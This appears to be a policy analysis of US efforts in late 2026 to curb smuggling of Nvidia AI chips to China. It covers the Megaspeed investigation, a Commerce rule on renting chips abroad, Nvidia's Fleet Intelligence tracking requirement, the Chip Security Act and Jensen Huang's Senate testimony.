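Lau and colleagues summarise *New York Times* reports that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling to China, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. Commerce handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025. A spokesman for Commerce said it had followed proper procedure, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On 23 November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List.

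Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after allegations about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied the directors.

On the day of the resignation, Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could carry out the Act's tracking measures. According to Newsroom America, he recalled them saying "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they had never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. Foster wants the Act to pass, which is a reason for some caution about his account, but it fits what Nvidia had demonstrated a year earlier. It also weakens the trade association's claim that the checks might be infeasible, although showing that a check works for a million chips is harder than building it.

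Foster also said that he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027. Like his plan of May 2025, it would require each advanced chip to have a licence to operate. Foreign buyers who suspected that location checks would lead to an off-switch now knew when he planned to propose one, although Congress would still have to pass a separate law.

### The rule on rented chips

On 16 November Commerce issued an interim rule on remote access, which took effect three days later. It covers Chinese companies that use restricted chips by renting time in data centres abroad instead of importing them. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, explains that exporters now need licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China and some other countries. An operator can also need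 a licence to start supplying such a company with computing power from chips it already has.

Commerce based the rule on shipments and on the use of the chips it covers. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let the department require licenses for remote access itself. Nvidia said in July that the proposal could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard. By the end of November, the company was supporting legislation to give the new rule explicit legal authority.

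Location checks can do little to enforce this rule, because they do not show who is using a chip. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 4,000 GPUs to a firm in Singapore, which resells the time to a developer in Beijing. To find the breach, BIS would need contracts, invoices and the Singapore firm's list of customers. The data centre's operator might not know about the developer, and could not inspect the developer's work if the developer used confidential computing.

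### Nvidia's order of 30 November

Nvidia announced on 30 November that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence. According to IANS, they would use it to prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits. Nvidia would also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips were still where they should be. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia was creating the post of chief compliance officer and would apply the remote-access rule worldwide.

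Software that Nvidia had offered as optional a year earlier thus became a condition of doing business for one group of customers. Nvidia gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no penalties or enforcement procedure. Nvidia's obvious sanction would be to refuse further sales, which would matter to a cloud company that wants Vera Rubin chips next year but not to a shell company that plans to order once and disappear.

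Requiring neoclouds to install the software fits the Megaspeed case and the rule on rented chips. It is less suited to Grunewald's typical case, in which the importer resells the chips without running a data centre. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, expected the announcement to affect Nvidia's business partners in Malaysia and Singapore, but only the cloud providers have to install the software.

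Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is fewer than CNAS's median estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024 alone. Nvidia's figure also includes customers who volunteered, and they are probably the least likely to smuggle. The deployment shows that the software works as a monitoring tool on a large scale, but not how well it detects diversion.

The order also makes Nvidia responsible for checking its own customers. Nvidia certifies the keys, runs the service and would lose revenue if it reported a large buyer. BIS could correct for this conflict of interest if its auditors inspected the servers and obtained fresh signatures from the GPUs. If they checked only the dashboard, they would be relying on labels supplied by the customer they suspect.

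### What the new duties would catch

The Act could reach companies that Nvidia's order does not, but its effect would depend on the method that Commerce chose.

| What the owner does | Nvidia's order | The Act, with audits | The Act, with timed and signed replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neocloud ships Blackwell servers to China and reconnects them under the old label | Missed, unless Nvidia measures the delay | Found at the next audit, if the auditor recognises dummies | Found at the next check |
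| The neocloud ships them and leaves them offline | They disappear from the dashboard | Found at the next audit, if the auditor recognises dummies | They do not reply |
| A shell company resells H100s from a warehouse | Not covered | Found at the next audit, if the company still exists | They do not reply, but the company may have gone |
| A data centre in Malaysia rents GPUs to a Chinese developer | Missed by the location check | Missed | Missed |

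Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining timed replies with inspections, which the June amendment would allow. The combination would probably catch a careless neocloud within days and a careful one within weeks, because even a company that faked its dashboard would have to explain why its GPUs could not reply to the landmark in Singapore in time. An owner who had copied the chips' keys could still fake the replies to the landmark, but could not deceive an inspector who examined the GPUs.

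Chips already abroad are a larger gap. The duty applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip after the rule takes effect. A buyer that received 1,000 H100s in 2025 would not have to add a mechanism while it kept them. If it later sold them to China, the sale would count as a re-export and the duty would apply, but a smuggler already breaking the main export rule would be unlikely to install tracking software. Commerce could ask existing owners for records of what they have, and BIS could visit them, but for several years a large share of the world's AI chips would probably not be subject to any compulsory check.

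Even a successful check would only lead to an investigation, and the chip would keep running. Officials could prosecute the seller or add it to the Entity List, as Commerce did with Megaspeed. Either step would matter most to companies that expect to keep buying American chips, and would help Commerce stop the next shipment.

### The hearing and the defence bill

In his opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang said that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). He cited the new software requirement as one of the company's steps against smuggling, but said that "no company alone can stop smuggling". This was a significant concession from the head of a company that had opposed tighter controls, since it implied that the government would have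 to do some of the checking.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, attacked Huang's earlier assurance that he had counted all of Megaspeed's chips. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), she says those chips are now reportedly turning up in data centres in Shanghai. If the reports are right, they illustrate that counting chips cannot show where they go afterwards. Warren also said Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China. If she meant the H200 licences, she was treating approvals as sales, and the records showed no deliveries by May.

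By then, the Chip Security Act was part of the negotiations over the annual defence bill. The version that the House passed had no comparable chip provisions, so it did not include Huizenga's amendment. In July, senators had decided to include the Act in a package of changes to their own version, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). The package also included the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China, and the Match Act, which would press US allies to restrict sales of chip-making equipment. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

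On 4 December Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, had agreed to include all three bills. He was the last negotiator who had to approve them, and he did so shortly before opening the hearing with Huang. Her anonymous sources said that the bills had changed little. She described the Chip Security Act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests that audits were still an acceptable way to comply.

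This made it likely that the Act would become law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The bills had also survived the stage at which the White House usually lobbies for changes. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had got a different chip bill removed from the defence package. As of 4 December 2026, negotiators had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it. If the final text keeps the June deadlines and the president signs the bill on 20 December, Commerce will have to report on the available methods by 18 July 2027, propose a rule by 16 September and require the first checks by 20 December 2027.
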